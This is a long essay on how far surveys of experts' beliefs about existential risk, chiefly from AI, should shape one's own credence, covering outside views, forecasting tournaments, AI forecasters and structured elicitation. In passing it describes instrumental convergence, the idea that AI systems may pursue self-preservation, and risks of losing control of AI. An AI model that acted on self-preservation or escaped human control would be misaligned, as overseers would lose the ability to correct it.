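# Surveying experts' beliefs about existential risk, and how far the results should change one's own

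## What it means to use experts' beliefs as an outside view

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Possible sources discussed in the literature include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence (AI). There are no past human extinctions to count, so people who want a probability often ask those who study the hazard what they believe. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities, on questions that data do not settle. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims covering 13 kinds of hazard and urged researchers to use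 structured forms of elicitation more widely. They also found that people in the field still cited badly made estimates when better ones existed.

Most readers come across expert opinion in a less orderly form. In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, and his colleague Evan Hubinger backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. On 11 September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited estimates from the institute's standing panel of experts. The panel had defined an AI-caused catastrophe as one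 that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and had put the chance of one at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

These figures concern different events over different periods, and those differences make the gap larger. Anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth of everyone, and 2050 falls well after the end of Hubinger's decade, so anyone who shares his view has to answer the panel's question with more than 10% as well. The panel answered 2%, so the two disagree by a factor of at least five, which differences in definition can't explain.

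More opinions are easy to find but don't help much. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10–20%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, will only say that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reported interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research had filmed with current and former AI lab staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, likened it to a coin toss. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*,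 quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave no number but described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Scribner notes that some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. Sources can even differ on which outcome one person's estimate refers to. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports that he sees a 25% chance of human extinction.

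An outside view is an estimate that sets aside the details of a case and relies on a class of comparable cases or on the judgments of comparable or better informed people. An inside view is an estimate that comes from reasoning about those details. The Greek site Insider.gr relayed Bloomberg's view of the risk from AI in *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* ("Will we all die from artificial intelligence?"). Bloomberg's answer was that nobody knows, that the second-best answer is "probably not", and that the Institute's surveys are the best attempt available. A reader who relies on those surveys is taking an outside view based on other people's judgments.

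### Where the two views come from

The idea of taking an outside view comes from psychology, and originally had nothing to do with polling experts. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is evidence about outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information includes how novels generally sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely far too much on singular information, and that planners are notorious for it. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people are bad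 at combining the chances intuitively. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take instead of imagining how this plan might fail.

They attached some arithmetic to this. Let *m* be the average outcome in the reference class (the set of similar cases), *x* the expert's intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and ρ the correlation between estimates of that sort and actual outcomes. The corrected estimate is

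*m* + ρ(*x* − *m*).

Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. The editor thinks that 80% of the time he could tell which of two manuscripts will sell better, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If the correlation were zero, the forecast would be the average of 4,000.

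The method needs an average and a measure of predictability, ideally from records, and nobody has records of either for human extinction. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that for some "essentially unique" forecasts, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, the expert has only singular information to go on.

The names "inside view" and "outside view" came later. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which bases a prediction on plans and scenarios. Its example, now the standard one, is a team Kahneman was on in 1976 that was writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. By the paper's account, the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development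 how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought this team was slightly worse placed than those. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished some eight years later.

People usually tell this as a story about planning, but it should also trouble anyone inclined to trust expert surveys, because the slips of paper were a respectable expert survey. The respondents knew the project intimately and had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting. *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman's later retelling, adds that he gathered the answers confidentially before any discussion, which is good practice. The answers agreed closely, and even the most cautious was too low by a factor of three. The curriculum expert, whom Kahneman names as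 Seymour Fox, had been as optimistic as the rest. It helped to ask him a different question, about cases he had seen.

Fox's figures came from memory, and Kahneman calls their accuracy "surely a fluke" that should not count as evidence for the outside view. He says the case for the outside view has to rest on the general argument that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

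### Past events and informed judges

An outside view can draw on the frequency of similar past events or on the opinions of informed people. Both let a reader avoid reasoning about the details, and they are easy to confuse.

For some hazards, a class of past events does exist. Beard and colleagues list asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions among those for which researchers have calculated an annual probability from the historical record. When an event has no precedent, researchers sometimes break it into steps that do and multiply the steps' conditional probabilities. This still depends a lot on judgment, though it looks more objective than asking people. Two estimates of the risk of a pandemic starting from influenza research used the same simple model and differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The historical record also leaves out some of the events that matter most, because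 it cannot include any that would have prevented the present observers from existing.

That gap weakens an argument that the Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, attributes to optimists about AI. They argue that most doomsday scenarios, from the population explosion to the Y2K bug, never came true because people noticed the problem and adjusted. These cases are a real reference class and deserve some weight, especially as evidence about how societies respond to warnings. But only survivors can compile such a list, so it would contain no extinctions however high the risk had been.

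In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), a former OpenAI researcher, listed what people in his circle meant by the phrase. The list began with reference class forecasting and also included extrapolating trends, blending several methods by feel, intuitively correcting for a suspected bias, suspecting that a claim sounds too weird to be true, and deferring to the many, which is where he put expert surveys. He put deference to the few ("the people I trust most") on a second list, of things people called the inside view, and one well-known forecasting model on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class, and complained that the good standing of reference classes was being "illicitly transferred" to everything else the phrase now covered.

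Kokotajlo's opening example could also have been about extinction. Someone had told him that because nobody has ever seen an "AGI takeoff" (the passage from AI of human-level generality to something far beyond it), any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would predict the next takeoff much better if the world had already been through many.

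If 60 of 100 surveyed researchers think the chance of extinction is above 5%, the 60% is a frequency of opinions. To say anything about how often the event happens, one would need a different reference class, a record of earlier occasions on which similar people gave similar probabilities and of what happened next. Weather forecasters have such a record. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature missed about as often as they should, and attribute this to repetition and prompt feedback. A poll of forecasters with that kind of record has the authority of a reference class, but without the record it is a collection of other people's inside views. Calling it an "outside" view makes it easy to forget that it still depends entirely on somebody's detailed reasoning, good or bad.

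Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far in asking people to drop the phrase "outside view". One reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy". Another commenter kept "inside view" and "outside view" for a difference that does seem real, between reasoning from mechanisms and reasoning from patterns, but gave up any suggestion that the outside view has science behind it. That is probably the sensible position. People need some way to say that they have set their own reasoning aside and are relying on someone else's, but saying so doesn't mean that the other person has a track record.

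### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for letting a survey of experts shape one's view of extinction runs as follows:

1. Some people have relevant knowledge that the reader lacks.
2. Elicitation reveals what those people believe.
3. It is possible to combine their answers into one figure.
4. The combined figure should move the reader's own credence.

Applied to tomorrow's temperature, all of this is easy to grant. Applied to extinction, each step comes under strain.

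Besides giving his number, Hubinger wrote in his post that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than the sharpest human minds. He is about as well placed as anyone alive to know whether Anthropic has a plan, but his number also depends on how fast AI improves, what governments do about it, and whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could manage it. Beard and colleagues observe that extinction risks tend to emerge where complex social, environmental and economic systems interact, and no one profession has expertise in all of them. Nobody has learned from past misses, either. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky summarise, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, and the truth typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Knowing more helped only partly, as their own respondents missed on 28%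 of ranges for the distance from New Delhi to Peking and still missed on 15% for London to Tel Aviv, which they knew better.

Survey answers may not reflect what experts believe. Hinton, after giving his 10–20% estimate, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". If he is right, some respondents may have no settled credence to report. Others may have one but overstate or understate it. International Business Times, in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, quotes Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which would imply that public estimates are too low. It also quotes the computer scientist Wendy Hall's remark that some of the alarm could be "PR and marketing" ahead of stock-market listings, which would imply that they are too high.

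The usual way to discourage forecasters from shading their estimates is to reward accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true credence. But applying it requires a known outcome and people left to pay and be paid, so a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction collects nothing. Beard and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's more general point that apocalyptic predictions are not open to experimental verification, "at least not more than once".

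Anyone scoring forecasts of human extinction could only ever do so after humanity had survived, and survival reveals very little about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over some period and another gives it 2%. If humanity survives, the first had assigned that outcome 90% and the second 98%. A reader who began by thinking each equally likely to have the right probability should, by Bayes' rule, raise their confidence in the second forecaster only from 50% to 52%.

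The answers are hard to combine because "above 10%" is a bound, "meaningful" is an adjective, and several of the September figures came with no date. The choice of respondents matters just as much. SMARTmania reports that Palisade's interviewers acknowledge that they found people through their own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. The respondents' views also may not be independent. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Perhaps people worry more as they learn more, or perhaps the company attracts and promotes people who are already worried, since worry about AI was one reason its founders left OpenAI. In the second case, agreement among ten of its researchers is not much better evidence than the opinion of one.

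How far experts' estimates should move a reader's own credence is a question for the theory of deference, but the old correction formula already shows the main difficulty. The weight on an expert's estimate, ρ, is supposed to come from a record of how well such estimates have done. For extinction ρ is unknown, but that doesn't make it zero, and a reader who relies on a private hunch instead is using an estimate that also has no record and usually has less information behind it. There is no safe class average to fall back on either. Beard and colleagues point out that the starting assumption matters far more here than in most of science, because so little evidence arrives to correct it. Someone who starts at 0.1% and someone who starts at 20% can both stay near where they started for life, unless they count the opinions of people who have studied the question more closely as evidence.

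## Who counts as an expert on events that have never happened

The argument's first premise is that some people know things about extinction risks that the reader doesn't. Two common ways to identify them are by how much they know about a subject and by how often their predictions come true. In most fields, people who know more also predict better. But when an event has never happened, someone may understand the hazard very well and have no record of predicting it.

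In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defined an expert as someone who has substantially more true beliefs about a domain than most people, and the skill to apply them to new questions. He separated a field's primary questions, which concern the subject itself, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what researchers make of it. Two people can know the literature equally well and still disagree about the primary questions, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Goldman was willing to call both of them experts in a weak sense.

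Many people are experts on secondary questions about AI risk, such as what arguments people have given for and against the claim that AI will kill everyone this century. Nobody can yet show that they are an expert on the primary question of whether it will, so researchers can't select survey respondents for that expertise.

Goldman also asked how a layperson should choose between rival experts. He listed five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they hold, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. He thought the last might be the best, because someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. No one could confirm a prediction of human extinction this way, so a track record has to come from predictions about something else.

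The psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgments were often right, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose judgments were often wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed to trust an expert's intuition when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that present cues predict later outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse may sense an infection in a premature baby before tests confirm it, because sick babies look subtly different and she soon learns whether she was right. An expert's own confidence does not indicate whether these conditions hold.

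They also observed that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and have no skill at others. An AI researcher may run hundreds of experiments and learn within days whether each change to a model helped, which ought to produce good hunches about the next experiment. The same researcher has had no such practice at judging whether governments will respond to a warning in time, but may feel just as sure of that judgment.

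These conditions apply to intuition, which experts can sometimes do without. Astronomers have no experience of large asteroids hitting Earth, but they can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory of motion. No comparable theory covers loss of control over AI or escalation in a nuclear crisis, so anyone who estimates those risks has to rely on judgment at some point.

The best-known test of that kind of judgment comes from politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on some 82,000 probability estimates he had collected over nearly two decades from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question offered three possible futures (more of something, less of it, or no change), and the expert divided 100% among them. The experts did only slightly better than if they had given each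 future an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the recent past. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields.

Tetlock's experts comfortably beat a group of undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, but knowing more than an attentive newspaper reader added little accuracy. How people thought mattered more. Those who fitted everything into one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy had fallen towards chance on questions five years ahead, whereas surveys about extinction usually ask about 2050 or 2100.

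### What each group knows

Technical researchers know a hazard firsthand. A virologist knows which changes make a virus spread more easily, and an AI researcher knows what the next systems can do before the public does. Nothing can replace this knowledge in judging the first half of many extinction scenarios, in which somebody builds or releases something dangerous. It helps much less with the second half, which depends on how institutions respond and whether any survivors could recover.

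Specialists in existential risk work mostly at universities and nonprofits, and compare hazards with one another. They are the experts on Goldman's secondary questions. They are also the most likely to have asked whether humanity would survive a pandemic that killed 99% of people, which few virologists have a professional reason to consider. But they get even less feedback than technical researchers, and they were not hired for the accuracy of their forecasts.

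A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of very accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within months or a few years. The term comes from a later project of Tetlock's, which entered a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence services and picked out the top few per cent of its volunteers. Superforecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they assign a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. They usually know less about the hazard than the other two groups do, and their records are weak evidence of how well they estimate very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is 1%. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster's record will look perfect even though every estimate was too low by a factor of ten.

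### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in particular hazards, forecast near-term events and the long-run risk of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarized the main findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

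The largest surprises were in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Both groups had thought this very unlikely so soon, and had also expected lower scores on three standard tests of language models.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
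| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Unlike humanity's survival, these results can help show which forecasters are more accurate. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. A reader who began with equal confidence in the two groups' views of AI progress should therefore be about 79% confident in the experts' view, based on that result alone. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would overcount the evidence, because the four results mostly reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected.

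Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

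Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. Tetlock had found much the same two decades earlier.

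The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk, and none was statistically significant. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether better forecasters are more or less worried about these risks. The test was not very powerful, because 38 questions, many of them easy, give a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. More questions will resolve in 2030.

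The misses on AI might still matter indirectly, if faster progress means more danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means an event that kills over 10% of people within five years. Someone who shares those estimates and used to expect slow progress should raise their own estimate of the risk as evidence of rapid progress comes in, but by at most a factor of five.

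LEAP should eventually supply a better track record. It began in the summer of 2025, and one round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), included near-term forecasts of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute looked forward to learning which panelists were most accurate and what those panelists believe about other topics. The institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet.

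Forecasts on one LEAP question already look too slow. The institute asked when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. By July 2026, several systems were too close to the superforecasters for the test to distinguish between them.

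### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' own forecasts of catastrophe in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a public dashboard updated weekly. For each question, four models each search the web and submit a probability, a short rationale and the main sources they used. The dashboard shows the equally weighted median of the four forecasts.

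The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It allows only one model from each family. The four at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Since they come from only two companies, their errors are probably less independent than those of four people picked at random from a panel.

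They forecast catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population, from AI or from any cause, with deadlines ranging from six months away to 2100. They also forecast whether AI will leave humanity disempowered, and how much harm will come from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. Harm can reach a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage; one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. The models' median forecasts for catastrophe on 10 September can be compared with those of LEAP's experts, who had answered similar questions in May and June.

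| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | AIRO (four AI models) | LEAP (median expert) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Individual models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The dashboard also has conditional forecasts. The models' forecast for the top score on the capabilities index in March 2027 was about 176. If the score is instead at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the ensemble's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42. The figures may vary between runs. The columnist Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* on 23 September, gave the 2050 figure for AI as less than 5%.

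The institute argues that these numbers should be taken seriously because the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy. The evidence is ForecastBench, a test that combines dataset questions, made from templates filled with economic, financial and similar time series, with market questions from public forecasting platforms. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found superforecasters still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101.

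Nine months later the gap had nearly closed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. For overall accuracy, the institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally good and got a p-value of 0.41, far too high to reject it. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

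The institute also acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, objected to this in *Not So Fast* (2026). It noted that its superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams. It also complained that some "market questions", such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, hardly test judgment about novel events, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts had once correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

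Other comparisons were initially less favourable to AI. *FutureEval spring results* reports that professional forecasters beat bots in a spring tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the bots had no access to the human forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of eleven analyses, found that no one had yet tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out luck or leakage (a model's search turning up information from after the event). By November the blogger Scott Alexander considered the matter settled, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

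Even if AI systems have beaten superforecasters, the ones that did so are mostly specialised, and Alexander puts general-purpose models like those on AIRO about six months behind them. That gap may soon close. The larger difficulty is that beating superforecasters on questions that resolve within months doesn't show that anyone, human or machine, can forecast 2050. The models' estimates are fairly close to those of LEAP's experts for 2030 but differ by a factor of three for 2050, and neither group has a track record over that longer period. Published human estimates may also have influenced the models, though they can't simply be copying LEAP, or they would have given 2%.

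Alexander writes that forecasting has gone worst on AI progress itself, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. He cites the 5% chance they gave in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics) that year. He adds that some experts don't see an anomaly here. If there is one, AI models and superforecasters are both weakest at forecasting AI progress, and the chance of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on that progress.

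### Who chooses to study a risk

Whether or not the people who study a risk judge it accurately, they chose to study it. Suppose one AI researcher in ten thinks extinction is a serious danger, and those who do are twenty times as likely as the others to go and work on it. Worried researchers would then outnumber the others in the field by about 20 to 9, making up about 69% of it, even if nobody had learned anything there. A survey of the specialists would find strong concern and a survey of their former colleagues would find little, mainly because of who had chosen to join the field.

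*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants were all domain experts and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, which makes it hard to separate the effect of knowing more about AI from the effect of having chosen to worry about it.

Selection alone doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since people who study a disease also tend to think it important, and they are often right. Conversely, AI researchers who dismiss the risk may never have looked at the arguments. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated their familiarity with four concepts from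 AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Many of the experts Field surveyed didn't know the safety literature. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People more familiar with the concept were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". Field also asked about scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew about it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes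 more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

Field found only weak correlations between familiarity with instrumental convergence and views on risk. Familiarity had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Its correlation with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was only 0.09. Since 77% of respondents agreed with that statement, many may think the risks are both overstated and worth some concern.

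People who work on AI safety can be expected to know its vocabulary and think it matters, so a small group of them could produce much of the pattern. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came through the AI safety fellowship that funded Field's study. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If their familiarity with the concept was, say, 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, the gap between the groups would by itself yield a correlation of about −0.17 (0.09 × 0.91 × 1.4 × −1.5), even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the rest.

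Even a strong correlation between knowing the terms and being worried could have either of two explanations. Researchers who read the arguments may find them convincing, in which case the unworried ones are missing something and their opinions should count for less. Or people who already worry may go on to read the literature, while others glance at it, find the premises implausible and stop. In that case concern leads to familiarity, and the opinions of those who know the terms carry no special authority. People who know the terms of astrology are presumably also more inclined to believe in it. Field also found that the more concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so each side has some grounds for calling the other uninformed.

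To tell the two accounts apart, one would have to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field tried this on a small scale by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it about as much as the magazine article did. This is weak evidence against the idea that unworried researchers just need to hear the arguments. But the reading took less than five minutes, which is too short to learn the literature, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. A better test would follow researchers for years and compare those who chose to study the subject with similar colleagues who were assigned to it.

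### Should policy use the numbers at all?

Extinction estimates therefore lack the backing that expert estimates usually have, and some critics conclude that governments should ignore them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in 2024 and reissued it two years later because, they said, the estimates had become no more rigorous. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

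One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can look up how often similar drivers have had accidents, and changing which drivers count as similar might move the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinctions of other species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory, which works for asteroids because the system is purely physical, but no such theory of AI and society exists. That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that such probabilities "carry no authority by themselves".

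They also argue on political grounds that governments owe the public an explanation for burdensome rules, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would impose real losses on particular people. They don't object to forecasts as research or as an aid to private decisions, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

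The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states one. Suppose a safety rule costs *C* and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a fraction *r*, and the catastrophe would cost *L*. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worth having if the probability *p* satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

If a rule costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of a $100 trillion loss by one tenth, it is worth the money only if that risk is above 0.1%. A government that looks at those figures and rejects the rule as not worth the money is acting as though the risk were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making this point when they remark that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. That attitude is sensible even though no reference class or validated model supports it either, because people can judge some things very unlikely without a method.

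The reply doesn't show that anyone's estimate is correct. A government could turn down the rule for other reasons, and even if it knows the threshold is 0.1%, it still doesn't know whether the real risk is above or below that. The political argument also still has some force, since citizens can fairly ask why one group's hunch should cost them money. But a government that leaves a dangerous technology alone exposes people to a risk that some of them reasonably reject, so the principle can't automatically favour inaction.

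Another reply is that forecasts with definitions and dates at least show where people disagree. Two people who each call the risk "serious" may never discover that their estimates differ, and without such forecasts nobody could have seen how far apart Hubinger and LEAP are. People can also check forecasts of harms small enough to survive. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance, and its median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from such observable losses, though he also wonders whether swapping estimates of doom has become a way to avoid talking about how to regulate AI.

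Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no validated method produced these probabilities, and that a policymaker who treats a 10% estimate like an actuary's has misunderstood it. That doesn't show that the estimates contain no information, or that policymakers can do without some view of how likely the danger is. How much the objection matters depends on the decision. LEAP's 2% and AIRO's 6% are both above the 0.1% threshold for the $10 billion rule, so the choice between them doesn't affect that decision. If the same rule cost $400 billion, the threshold would be 4%, and the government would have to decide which forecasters to believe with very little evidence.

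## How structured elicitation works

In a structured elicitation, organisers choose a group of experts, put the same carefully written questions to all of them, and record how they reach their answers. Evan Hubinger, by contrast, gave his estimate in a post online, so nobody asked him what would count as AI killing everyone or which considerations had moved him most. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the use of structured elicitation during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and in work on aviation safety, public health and the earthquake resistance of utilities.

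Morgan (2014), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* against using elicitation as a cheap way to avoid doing research. Morgan thinks organisers should turn to experts only when the best available research still can't support a timely decision.

### From choosing experts to writing it all down

Guides divide elicitation into steps differently (*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* has seven), but most follow a similar order, and each step guards against a particular kind of error.

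A panel's judgements can be unreliable if its members know too little or all belong to one school of thought, so organisers look for people who have studied the subject and disagree about it. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* puts knowledge of the subject ahead of training in probability, presumably because doctors can learn about percentiles more easily than statisticians can learn medicine.

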